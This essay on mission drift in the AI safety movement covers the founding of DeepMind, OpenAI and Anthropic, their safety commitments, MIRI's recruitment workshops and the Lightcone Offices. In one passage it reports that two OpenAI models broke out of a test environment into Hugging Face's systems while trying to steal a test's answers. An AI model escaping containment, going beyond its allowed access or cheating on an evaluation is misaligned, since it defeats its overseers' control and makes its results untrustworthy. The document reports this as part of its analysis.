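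Competition also affects whom microlenders serve. *Banks and Microbanks* (Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch, 2013) found that microlenders made smaller loans and reached more women where ordinary banks were more widespread, especially if the microlenders relied on commercial funding. A likely explanation is that the banks had already taken the better-off customers, so microlenders had to look for poorer ones. Commercial funding may therefore lead a lender toward either richer or poorer customers, depending on whom other lenders already serve.

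### Two Bolivian lenders and their recruits

*Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* (2010), by Julie Battilana and Silvia Dorado, examines what happens inside an organisation when people arrive from another profession, which loan records do not show. It compares two commercial lenders in Bolivia, Banco Solidario (BancoSol) and Caja de Ahorro y Préstamo Los Andes. Battilana and three co-authors retold the story in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2012.

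BancoSol grew out of a nonprofit that could not meet the demand for its loans, and it became a regulated bank in 1992. It needed to understand both poor borrowers and banking, so it hired people with experience in one or the other and planned to train them to work together. Francisco Otero, its first chief executive, spoke of "converting social workers into bankers and bankers into social workers". The training failed, and the two groups resented each other and fought so much that the bank could hardly operate.

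Los Andes opened three years later, having learned from BancoSol's trouble. It hired university graduates with almost no work experience and trained them as loan officers to care about both the social mission and running the business. It based their pay on the number and quality of their loans, and set quality standards meant to protect the mission. Training novices slowed its growth at first, but the approach lasted better than BancoSol's, and BancoSol later adopted something similar.

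Battilana and Dorado concluded that a lender with two aims needs a common identity, or its staff will split into factions. In their view, hiring and training are the most important early ways to create one, although neither removes the tension entirely. Pinz and Englert (2024), in *Organizing logic multiplicity in hybrid organizations*, studied nonprofit microlenders and also pointed to staff development, incentives and culture as ways to pursue both aims together.

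The conflict among BancoSol's staff was not itself mission drift. According to the Stanford article, an organisation that hires everyone from one sector will have fewer conflicts but a higher risk of drift, because its staff fall back on the habits of their previous jobs. BancoSol had social workers on staff who could object to drift. Its average loan rose after it became a bank, but it still lent mainly to very small businesses. *Banco Solidario SA, la estrategia de recuperación 2000-2004*, a 2005 case study, attributes a decline in its performance by mid-2000 to both internal and external causes, and reports that by 2004 it had become the top-rated institution in the Bolivian financial system. BancoSol evidently survived its bad start with mixed recruits, and it now has more than a million small-business clients, according to UNEP FI, the United Nations' partnership with the finance industry.

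Two lenders in one country cannot establish a general rule, especially when one could learn from the other's mistakes. Both also survived long enough to become famous, and other lenders may have trained novices just as carefully and still closed. According to *The Failure of Hybrid Organizations* (2021), a study of the Zambian lender CETZAM, success stories dominate microfinance research and accounts of failure are very rare.

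Statistical evidence from community banks suggests that the effect of mixing backgrounds depends on how stable conditions are. IESE Business School summarises research on the banks' founding boards, some of which combined people from finance and community organisations. These mixed boards were more likely to get their bank open in stable periods, but more likely to divide and give up in turbulent ones. Few fields change faster than AI, so a safety group that mixes researchers with start-up founders should probably expect more disagreement than a community bank in a stable period.

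A student club that recruits first-year students has some of Los Andes's advantage, because few of them have settled professional habits. A programme that recruits working engineers is more like BancoSol. But Los Andes employed its recruits, trained them on the job and based part of their pay on making the right sort of loan. An AI safety course lasts a few weeks, after which the participants' employers train them and set their pay. The Bolivian experience is therefore a better guide to choosing a group's own staff and organisers than to predicting where its participants will work.

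## DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic: laboratories with roots in the safety community

Some critics think the AI safety community, unlike the YMCA or the microfinance lenders, set up organisations that made its original problem worse. People worried about AI risk helped found, fund or make introductions for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which went on to build many of the most powerful AI models. If these companies would not exist without the community, its main effect so far may have been to speed up development of the technology it worries about.

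### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, hoping to bring about superhuman AI as soon as possible. He soon decided that such a system would be dangerous unless someone first worked out how to make it safe, and the institute changed its purpose. From 2006 it ran the Singularity Summit, a public conference where scientists, entrepreneurs and futurists discussed biology and brain research as well as AI. The Summit gave the tiny institute a much wider audience, including rich technology investors such as Peter Thiel, who was also one of the institute's main donors.

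Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the 2010 Summit in San Francisco. They had met at University College London and were planning a company to build AI that could match people across a wide range of tasks, an idea that few investors then took seriously. Cade Metz's history of the field, *Genius Makers* (2021), describes how they met Thiel through Yudkowsky at a party at Thiel's house. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, talked about chess instead of asking for money, and Thiel invited them back to present their plans. Thiel's fund invested early in DeepMind, as did Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has given heavily to AI safety groups. Google bought the company in 2014.

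Hassabis and Legg arrived at the Summit with their plan already made, so it did not turn two safety researchers into company founders. It may have helped them find money sooner. Without it, another investor might have come along within months, or DeepMind might have stayed small for years, and we cannot tell which from a single case. Legg shared the institute's worries, and in 2011 he told readers of LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky had started, that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". The founders also made Google promise an ethics board as a condition of the sale, although Google never announced its members.

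The institute later narrowed its work again. It sold the Summit at the end of 2012, renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and concentrated on mathematical research.

### A nonprofit to rival Google

Elon Musk had invested in DeepMind and feared what Google might do with it. In 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That May he wrote to Musk that humanity was almost certainly going to develop AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They responded to the danger by setting out to build the technology themselves, believing they would manage it better.

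That December they and several others announced OpenAI, a nonprofit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity without having to earn a return. Donors pledged $1 billion, most of which never arrived. Few of its first staff came from safety groups. According to a 2016 account in Wired, Greg Brockman, one of the founders, asked the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio for the names of the field's best researchers, invited ten candidates to a winery in the Napa Valley and persuaded all but one to join. Google or Facebook would gladly have hired most of them. OpenAI therefore moved people between employers more than it drew them into AI, but it gave Google a serious competitor.

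OpenAI's public-spirited purpose helped it to recruit. In a January 2016 email that the company released eight years later, its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Some engineers therefore joined for an openness that OpenAI's leaders already expected to reduce.

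The safety community became more involved in OpenAI after its founding. Dario Amodei joined in 2016 and Paul Christiano in 2017, and both worked on the early RLHF research. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, took a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to bring more benefit than the money. It also disclosed that Amodei and Christiano were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

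Amodei later helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that showed how much AI could improve through scale. He had been hired for safety research and became central to capabilities work without changing employer, so a count of alumni by company would not show the change.

### OpenAI's changing form and its safety teams

OpenAI made its largest legal changes in public. In its 2018 charter, it defined its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work) benefits everyone. It also promised to stop competing with any safety-minded project that came close to building such a system first, and warned that it expected to publish less. In 2019 it created a company that could take investment, saying it would need billions of dollars for computers and staff. The company capped its first investors' returns at 100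 times what they put in, and Microsoft invested $1 billion a few months later.

In October 2025 OpenAI's for-profit company became a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The original nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had examined the plan and negotiated conditions. OpenAI made these decisions openly, as the March of Dimes did when it moved to birth defects, but they still had consequences like those Burton Clark found in California's adult schools. OpenAI now had investors to satisfy and customers to keep, so it had to release products that people would pay for.

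OpenAI's treatment of its safety teams looks more like goal displacement. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI broke up the team. The company's official mission had not changed, but Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

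Later in 2024, OpenAI disbanded a team that advised on readiness for advanced AI, and in February 2026 it disbanded another devoted to its mission. Such reorganisations are weaker evidence than Leike's account, because a company can close a team and give its members the same work in other teams. OpenAI still employs a head of safety and managers of alignment research. Yearly figures for the computing power and staff it devotes to safety would be better evidence than a list of team names.

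OpenAI also changed the mission statement in its tax filings. In its filing for 2023, it described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", free of any need to generate a financial return. The filing for 2024 omitted both the word "safely" and the clause about money. The shorter version closely follows the 2018 charter, although critics treated the change as a confession. OpenAI had taken on investors five years before the change, so, as at the YMCA, the wording changed years after the activities did.

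OpenAI has also sometimes put safety first. In July 2026 it disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models were trying to steal the answers to a test OpenAI had set them. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development, according to *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Goal displacement at OpenAI is therefore incomplete, although the company paused only after its models had broken into another company's systems.

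### Anthropic and its promise to pause

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several senior colleagues, some of whom had built GPT-3, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Of the three laboratories, it has the closest ties to the safety community. Tallinn led its first funding round of $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a major donor to AI safety work and later convicted of fraud, led the next round of $580 million.

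In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains the reasoning behind Anthropic. He believed that the size of the risk depended on how companies built AI, so a careful company could lower it across the industry by publishing its safety techniques and setting an example. He calls this the "Race to the Top", and recruitment is one of its main mechanisms. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice.

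If this works, an engineer who joins Anthropic can improve safety at Google without working there, a benefit that no list of alumni and their employers would show. Amodei's evidence is his own experience of hiring, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices whether or not those practices decided their choice of employer, so rival companies may get a false idea of what recruits care about. Mowshowitz, who considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, also argues that its example encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. Amodei accepts part of this, writing that the strategy works best for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

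Anthropic's best-known attempt to bind itself was its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The company promised to stop training more powerful models if their abilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that such promises made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development only if it believed that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

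Anthropic announced the change openly and gave its reasons, but those reasons fit goal displacement fairly well. Anthropic had wanted to be at the frontier to make AI safer, and when a safety promise threatened its place there, it gave up the promise. The party officials Robert Michels studied likewise avoided anything that might endanger the party. Anthropic argues that if one company paused, less careful ones would take the lead. If that is true, dropping the promise served the original aim. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, wrote in its *AI Safety Newsletter #69* that this reasoning is dangerous because looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives every company a reason to loosen its commitments again.

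Some people had never put much faith in the promises. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, thought Anthropic had always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm its chatbots could already do. Some employees lost faith while working there. Earlier in February, Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026) reported the resignation of Mrinank Sharma, who wrote of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most".

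On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declared that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and accused it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public. According to Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, the Center for AI Safety's announcement also objected to the loss of the pause commitments and to Anthropic's lobbying on safety bills. The center said that day that it had joined the coalition, but its newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks's *AISN #86* (2026), reports that it led the effort and that the statement gathered more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

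Many of the signatories oppose Anthropic for reasons that have little to do with safety. They include advocates of freely available models, a co-founder of the rival company xAI and the founder of a movement to build AI as fast as possible, so the list is a poor guide to what the safety field thinks of Anthropic. But Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, also signed. MIRI's conference had helped DeepMind find an investor sixteen years earlier, and now its president was publicly condemning the laboratory with the closest ties to MIRI's own community.

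Twelve days later Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted to improve alignment and better protect the model against theft, and that no safety incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that the company will try waiting 14 days before it uses any new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

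So Anthropic did slow down by itself, nine months after withdrawing its promise to do so, but it now chooses when and for how long. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on the later stages of training, which it would have had to do anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a pretence on that scale, but outsiders cannot check. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the essay but thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an agreement with China. Amodei considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

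A different reader of the same post noticed that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to safety work. Amodei had moved from safety to capabilities during his career at OpenAI. At both companies, management or circumstances could change what a person worked on, so the work a recruit is hired for predicts only their initial effect.

### What worried employees do

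A July 2026 statement gives some idea of what people who take AI risk seriously do once they work at a laboratory. In "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They mainly feared that AI systems would take over AI research and improve faster than anyone could understand or control. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, signed the statement and reprints the full text in *Import AI 467*.

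The signatories did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that those he had spoken to wanted the ability to arrange a pause later, not a pause now. According to the text, they turned to Washington because every company is under pressure not to slow down alone.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on 28 July. It has 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. Of the signatories, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. They include the heads of several safety teams, but also people who build the models. At least five from OpenAI listed pretraining in their job titles. One of them, David Clyde, wrote of being "quite afraid" of every path that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, thought it prudent to be able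 to slow down, since AI was doing more of the team's work every month. An operations manager at Anthropic called the industry's course "insane and suicidal" without international rules.

Clyde and Joseph were worried, said so publicly and worked on the stage of training that makes models more powerful. This counts against a simple version of the defenders' case, in which concerned people inside a laboratory hold it back. The two also do not fit the critics' picture, in which people who work at a laboratory gradually lose their concern, because they were still worried. They believed that stopping alone would achieve nothing, which is also the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise.

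The list can't show how common this is. Each of the four companies employs thousands of people, most of whom did not sign. The list also doesn't record who came to AI through a safety group. Amodei and Pachocki both signed, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees who agreed with their chief executive therefore took little risk by signing, although nearly a quarter of the signatories still stayed anonymous.

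It would mean more if the statement later changed how the companies behaved. In a post that Fortune (2026) quoted in early September, Anthropic mentioned its employees' signatures and promised to say more about how it would help to pace AI development. Two months later, it delayed its next model. But the Hugging Face break-in and growing political pressure pushed in the same direction, so nobody can say how much the employees contributed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the temporary changes of pace made by then were a good first step, but that the companies still seemed to lack serious preventive controls.

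A few people leave, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher on the July list who announced his resignation from Anthropic six weeks later. Fortune reported that Coxon, who had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, said both cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. An alumni survey would have counted Coxon as laboratory staff in August but not in October.

### Did the safety community speed up AI?

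In 2026 Asya Bergal, who works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, published a case for doing more field-building. One reader replied that field-building, loosely construed, had led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The reader thought that if those labs were counted, field-building had probably done far more harm than good, but was not sure they should be counted.

The argument holds only if the community made the laboratories appear sooner or grow faster than they otherwise would have, and if this brought dangerous AI closer. The evidence for the first condition differs by laboratory. DeepMind got an introduction and some early money from the community. OpenAI got its stated reason for existing, and later a grant and several important researchers, but most of its first engineers came from elsewhere. Anthropic got its founders' motive and most of its early money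 from the community, but its founders were already building frontier models at OpenAI and could have continued there, so the effect of their leaving was to add one more competitor.

Each founding also contributed to the next. Musk and Altman started OpenAI partly because Google owned DeepMind, and the Amodeis left OpenAI to run a laboratory their own way. The safety community therefore bears some responsibility for all three laboratories if the introduction to Thiel was decisive, but its share of the blame is smaller at every later step if DeepMind would have found another investor within a year.

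Oliver Habryka runs the organisation behind LessWrong, and his team closed a shared office in Berkeley in 2023 partly for fear of speeding up AI. He thought it plausible but not obvious that the safety community had done more harm than good. He argued that anyone who counts the harms this broadly has to count the benefits just as broadly. The community has long warned about AI in public, from evidently altruistic motives, and is one of the few places people turn to for ideas about what to do. Habryka thought these benefits could outweigh the harm from speeding up AI.

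Bergal gave a similar answer. If field-building is blamed for the laboratories, it should also get credit for the whole movement concerned with catastrophic risks, and Bergal's intuition is that the world would be worse off without that movement. Bergal also did not think slower progress would have given people much useful time, because they would have faced the same dangers later, with less understanding of them and less time to prepare once they arrived.

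It is fair to count both benefits and harms, but the same counterfactual test has to apply to each. A defender who says that somebody else would have founded DeepMind must also consider that others might have warned about AI. Computer scientists had been raising the alarm since the 1950s, and some of the field's most famous researchers did so again after ChatGPT appeared. The movement's warnings may have been earlier and better prepared than other people's would have been, and the laboratories may also have appeared earlier than their replacements would have, but how much earlier is a guess in both cases. Bergal's answer also calls for caution because it rests mainly on intuition and comes from someone who helps to fund the programmes in question.

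Bergal's other claim, that any further acceleration will be much smaller than in the past, has better support. In 2010 few investors would fund general AI, and one introduction could matter a great deal. In November 2026 Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in one share sale, over 500 times what Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away in 2025. Companies with that much money will find engineers with or without extra recruits from student clubs. This argument is about the average recruit, though, and someone who founds another laboratory or makes an important discovery could still matter more than hundreds of ordinary hires.

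Bergal and Habryka disagree more about which programmes to run than about how to count their benefits and harms. Bergal expects most efforts by thoughtful, well-informed people to do good. Habryka thinks some programmes are predictably very good and others predictably very bad. By Habryka's rough test, a programme is likely to do harm if it mostly moves people into places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, and likely to do good if it puts them where their main incentive is to help others understand accurately what is happening.

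The test counts against programmes that send most of their graduates to frontier laboratories, even to safety teams, because the laboratories can reassign them. It is harder to apply to an event open to everyone. The Singularity Summit aimed to help the public think about the future of AI and placed nobody in a job, so it would probably have passed. Yet its most important result may have been a conversation about chess at a party between Demis Hassabis and Peter Thiel, who later invested in DeepMind.

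## Recruitment workshops and a shared office in Berkeley, 2018 to 2023

At the end of 2017, five years after selling the Singularity Summit, MIRI announced that it wanted to hire about ten researchers within two years. Its new projects involved building software, so it looked for candidates among working programmers, many of whom had never thought much about AI safety. In February 2018 it began running workshops for these programmers with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. In 2021 Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, opened a free shared office in Berkeley for people who already worked on AI risk and related causes.

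The workshops sought out people from outside the field, and the office came to admit people for their standing in a wider movement. Both projects kept their official purpose, and neither became a general AI community. People who ran them later wrote frankly about the harm they might have done.

### Four days in Bodega Bay

MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* describes the workshops of the same name (AIRCS) as four days of classes, discussions and walks in a former bed-and-breakfast near the Californian coast, two hours' drive from Berkeley. Attendance was free, and MIRI covered participants' flights from anywhere in the world. Each workshop had about 15 participants. Roughly half of the teaching was about reasoning and half about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

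The organisers particularly wanted functional programmers, who build software out of mathematical functions, because MIRI wrote much of its research code that way and believed their way of thinking suited the problem. Edward Kmett, a prominent functional programmer who joined MIRI in 2018, attended eight to ten workshops, partly to learn which ways of talking about AI risk worked with functional programmers.

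In September 2018, MIRI (2018) described the workshops as invitation-only and aimed at potential hires with strong engineering backgrounds. CFAR's *August Newsletter* (2019) later invited computer scientists "with or without previous interest in AI safety". AIRCS therefore had a wide audience, but it covered a narrow subject and recommended only a few careers. It also had little financial reason to maximize attendance, because Open Philanthropy gave MIRI about $2.65 million over two years for general support, and MIRI planned to spend some of it on the workshops.

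The workshop also served as a long job interview. In *AIRCS Workshop*, a programmer named Arthur says he attended while MIRI was considering him for an internship, and found it awkward to be open about his feelings in front of possible employers. Buck Shlegeris, who was recruiting for MIRI, replied that Arthur was smart and a good programmer, but that even before the workshop he had doubted whether Arthur knew enough about AI safety. The workshop confirmed that doubt, and MIRI made no offer.

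This was a careful way to choose staff, but most participants would not get a job at MIRI, even if the workshop interested them. They went home knowing more about how powerful AI might become, and few other safety organisations could hire them.

### What the organisers counted

MIRI ran eight workshops in 2018. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reports that one participant from that year joined full time, four took internships and about ten had good prospects of joining within a year. Several others went to other safety organisations. MIRI (2019) reported eight more workshops in 2019 and planned ten for 2020. By then it usually found new staff through AIRCS.

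CFAR's *Progress Report & Future Plans* (December 2019) gives the fullest count. Twelve AIRCS graduates had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research, and CFAR believed the workshops had played a real part in nine of those moves. MIRI had hired six graduates. Sixteen workshops of about 15 people gave some 240 places, so roughly one place in twenty had led to a safety job or internship. The share of people was a little higher because some attended more than once. CFAR expected more such moves, since its earlier programmes had often taken a couple of years to affect careers. However, three of the twelve had already left their positions and were not working as alignment researchers.

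AIRCS's share of the credit is less certain. In August, CFAR had counted eight graduates in new full-time safety jobs, about half of whom said the workshops had played a substantial role. The December figure of nine out of twelve includes internships and is based on CFAR's own judgement of whether the workshops had only a "non-trivial" effect or more. CFAR admitted that it had limited ability to track the workshops' effects, and that neither it nor the participants could say with confidence what the participants would have done without them.

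Still, a dozen recruits mattered in such a small field. CFAR counted 66 technical alignment researchers across MIRI, two university centres, and the alignment teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. It found that 38 of them had attended a workshop of some kind, and that workshops had helped bring at least 15 into the field.

All these figures count only people who went into safety work. They leave out anyone who went to build more powerful models, as at least one participant did.

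### The participant who joined OpenAI

In an online discussion years later about whether MATS should recruit more founders and field-builders, someone who had spent much of 2018 to 2020 helping MIRI recruit at AIRCS described their clearest effect on any participant. The participant seemed quite uninterested in working on AI safety when their conversations began, but by the end reported deciding to work on it. A few months later, the participant left a job outside machine learning to do capabilities work at OpenAI, and was still doing that work when the recruiter wrote about it.

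The recruiter called this "paradoxical impact", by analogy with drugs that act on the intended part of the body but have the opposite of the intended effect. The recruiter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm overall, and mainly criticized AIRCS for achieving too little.

This is better evidence about one person's career than a list of alumni and their employers. The recruiter knew what the participant thought before and after the conversations, and the participant had been working outside machine learning, so it is easy to believe the workshop made a difference.

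The anecdote cannot show how often this happened, because it is one person's memory of the participants they happened to talk to. A complete reversal is also easier to notice and remember than a small push, such as when someone who arrived half persuaded later joined MIRI. Comparing this one case with CFAR's nine would also be misleading, because CFAR looked for safety careers and no one made a similar search for other careers.

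We also don't know why the participant chose OpenAI. They may have hoped to influence the company from inside, which many people concerned about AI then considered reasonable. Someone from MATS replied that OpenAI was not yet a "pariah" among safety researchers when AIRCS was running, and that some companies MATS alumni join may become pariahs later. The harm also depends on whom OpenAI would have hired instead. If the next candidate was nearly as good, the participant's move did little to speed up AI.

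In the recruiter's view, brief, persuasive programmes can redirect decades of someone's work with a few conversations, but recruiters have little time to get to know the person and almost no control over what they do next. The recruiter suggested that the people who are easiest to persuade quickly may also have the least settled views about what would help. If so, programmes that welcome people with no previous interest in safety should expect more such reversals than programmes whose applicants have thought about it for years. This is plausible, but the recruiter had no figures to support it.

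The pandemic stopped the workshops in early 2020. MIRI later dropped the research programmes it had been hiring for, which removed the main reason to restart the workshops.

### An office for people in good standing

The Lightcone Offices opened in August 2021 and closed on 24 March 2023. Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, who ran them, explained the closure to users in January 2023 and reprinted those messages in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023). Rent cost $70,000 a month, food and drink about $35,000 and contractors about $5,000. Lightcone's staff time, at perhaps $75,000 a year, brought the total to about $1.4 million a year. Some of the later discussion used a figure of $2.2 million, which is wrong because it counts the yearly cost of staff time as a monthly one.

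Habryka and Pace estimated that 500 to 600 people used the offices, including guests and people who came only for parties. More than a hundred had roughly permanent access. Three organisations had their main office there: FAR (technical safety research), AI Impacts (research on how AI may develop) and Encultured (a start-up). Participants in MATS also worked there for about two and a half months at a time.

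Lightcone invited people whose work on risks to human survival its team respected, and kept out people who had broken important norms or would drive others away. It also invited people and organisations in good standing in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. One sign of good standing was a large grant from Open Philanthropy or FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried ran.

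Pace wrote that good standing had dominated his choices in the last year. This increasingly brought in people who, as far as he knew, had done no great work, and he did not believe they were there because they cared about ethics. The office had kept its purpose but had left much of the judgement about who served that purpose to funders and the wider movement. This resembles goal displacement, although the office was never open to the public and never charged a fee. Free space and generous grants were enough to attract people who wanted the benefits.

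### Why Lightcone closed it

Several of Habryka's reasons concerned the laboratories. He cited the safety community's part in founding them, and he suspected that much alignment research was hard to tell apart from capabilities research because researchers gained credit by presenting the same work as both. He also thought talk of AI risk had mostly made people excited about building advanced AI. The participant who left AIRCS for OpenAI is the sort of case he had in mind. But his claims covered a whole community over many years, and he did not name anyone whom the office had sent to a laboratory.

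Habryka's worry about status was closer to what critics of broadening fear. He felt that the people around him were adopting the machine-learning field's view of who deserved respect, and that newcomers now needed cutting-edge technical knowledge before they felt allowed to contribute. He distrusted the field's status rankings and incentives, which he called "quite well-optimized to cause human extinction". If the most admired researchers in a building are the ones a laboratory would most like to hire, ambitious newcomers will learn to want the same jobs, whatever the organisers tell them. Habryka acknowledged that his evidence was weak. He felt personally threatened by the change and suspected that he might be inventing sophisticated reasons for disliking a more professional environment.

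Pace said more about careerism. He thought many newcomers were looking for an interesting, well-paid job among pleasant, clever people. One user told him that they often could not tell whether a newcomer was interested in the research or was trying to work out how the community handed out rewards, because the questions sounded the same. Another person had joined the office to find "the next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano", but admitted to knowing little about Yudkowsky. People who choose work for pay and pleasant company can easily move to a laboratory that offers more of both, but Pace did not say that these newcomers had done so.

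Pace thought the office had invested too much in people before getting to know them. For the MATS participants, he would have preferred a four-day AIRCS-style workshop, followed by longer support for fewer people. That would have screened out some careerists, though AIRCS shows that a four-day workshop can't guarantee what participants will work on later.

Other reasons had little to do with capabilities. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and Habryka saw the fraud there as an extreme result of a wider tendency in effective altruism to treat honesty as negotiable when the stakes seemed high. He had already written much of his list of worries in October, and the collapse reduced his trust further. Running a second site was also a burden. Pace thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of his working week there to understand how it was going, and he was disappointed that so few new collaborations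 had come out of it.

The two men also gave these reasons different weight. Pace said afterwards that he had thought the office worth running for most of its life, and wanted to leave mainly because Lightcone could do something better with its time. Habryka doubted whether it was helping at all. Lack of money did not force the decision, since Pace expected that Open Philanthropy would have kept funding the office. The closure therefore does not show that both men had concluded the office was supplying talent to the laboratories.

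### Objections to the case for closing

One reader asked how the office itself was supposed to have caused the harms on the list. A movement can do harm overall while some of its projects do good, and the reader had the impression that people at the office disapproved of speeding up AI. The reader also objected that Habryka and Pace had listed only harms.

Pace answered by describing how such an office could do damage. A capable and charismatic person with terrible ethics gets in because of their good standing, recruits talented people who believe they will be doing good, and leads them into something corrupt. He thought the office would have invited Bankman-Fried if it had existed five years earlier. The same thing could happen with a founder who wanted staff for a new AI laboratory. This is a possible mechanism, but Pace did not claim that it had happened at Lightcone. His evidence from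 the office was partly encouraging. After interviewing the leaders of the three resident organisations and 13 other users, he was more hopeful about such projects because he had learned of benefits he had not known about.

A different objection was that the argument depends on alignment being very hard. A reader who had cut their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 80% to somewhere between 1% and 10% thought Habryka and Pace had done an enormous amount of good. Another commenter reasoned that if researchers can solve alignment by testing and improving real systems, helping more of them is worth some acceleration of AI, but if the problem is much harder, the extra researchers achieve little while the acceleration still does harm.

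That is partly right, and it explains why people who agree about what happened at the office can disagree about whether it was good. But a further reply pointed out that an easier problem does not by itself make the office useful. The people it supported would still need to have done work that others would not have. The complaints about careerism and dishonesty apply however hard alignment turns out to be. The optimistic reader also agreed with closing the office.

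One commenter guessed that, without the office, its users would have done the same work about a third less productively, since many could afford their own desks. The commenter meant this as a criticism of the expense, but it also implies a limit to the harm the office could have done. If most users would have continued the same research elsewhere, closing the office kept few of them away from the laboratories. The exceptions would be people who met an employer or a co-founder there.

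Figures on users' later jobs could have settled some of this, but Habryka and Pace published none, only a graph of weekly visitors with keycards. Their account is good evidence of what two well-placed observers had come to fear and of how the office's admissions had changed, but it does not show whether using the office led anyone into capabilities work.

### Charging for the next building

Lightcone later opened Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley that mainly hosts conferences and programmes. In 2025 a reader asked how this differed from the office that Lightcone had regretted. The reply was that Lightcone now charges for most things, which makes people less inclined to flatter the organisers. Only 10 to 20 people, including Lightcone's staff, have a permanent place there, and Lightcone expects that number to grow very slowly. It chooses the programmes it supports over the long term more carefully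 than it chose the office's users, but it also holds large events for people from neighbouring communities.

So Lightcone became stricter about whom it supports every day, while opening its weekend events to a wider public without giving every visitor a desk, free meals and a claim to be part of the community. But charging visitors makes Lightcone depend on paying customers, as the YMCA did, and some of those with the most money to spend on AI events are companies that build AI.

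## Student groups: safety clubs beside and within general AI clubs

There are about 70 university AI safety groups, according to *AI safety university organizing*, which collects the opinions of organisers from 13 of them. A few years earlier there were almost none. Many grew out of effective altruism clubs. They now recruit on campuses where other students run clubs for building AI products or learning to use AI at work, so their organisers soon have to decide how similar to be to those clubs.

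### What the clubs do and who pays for them

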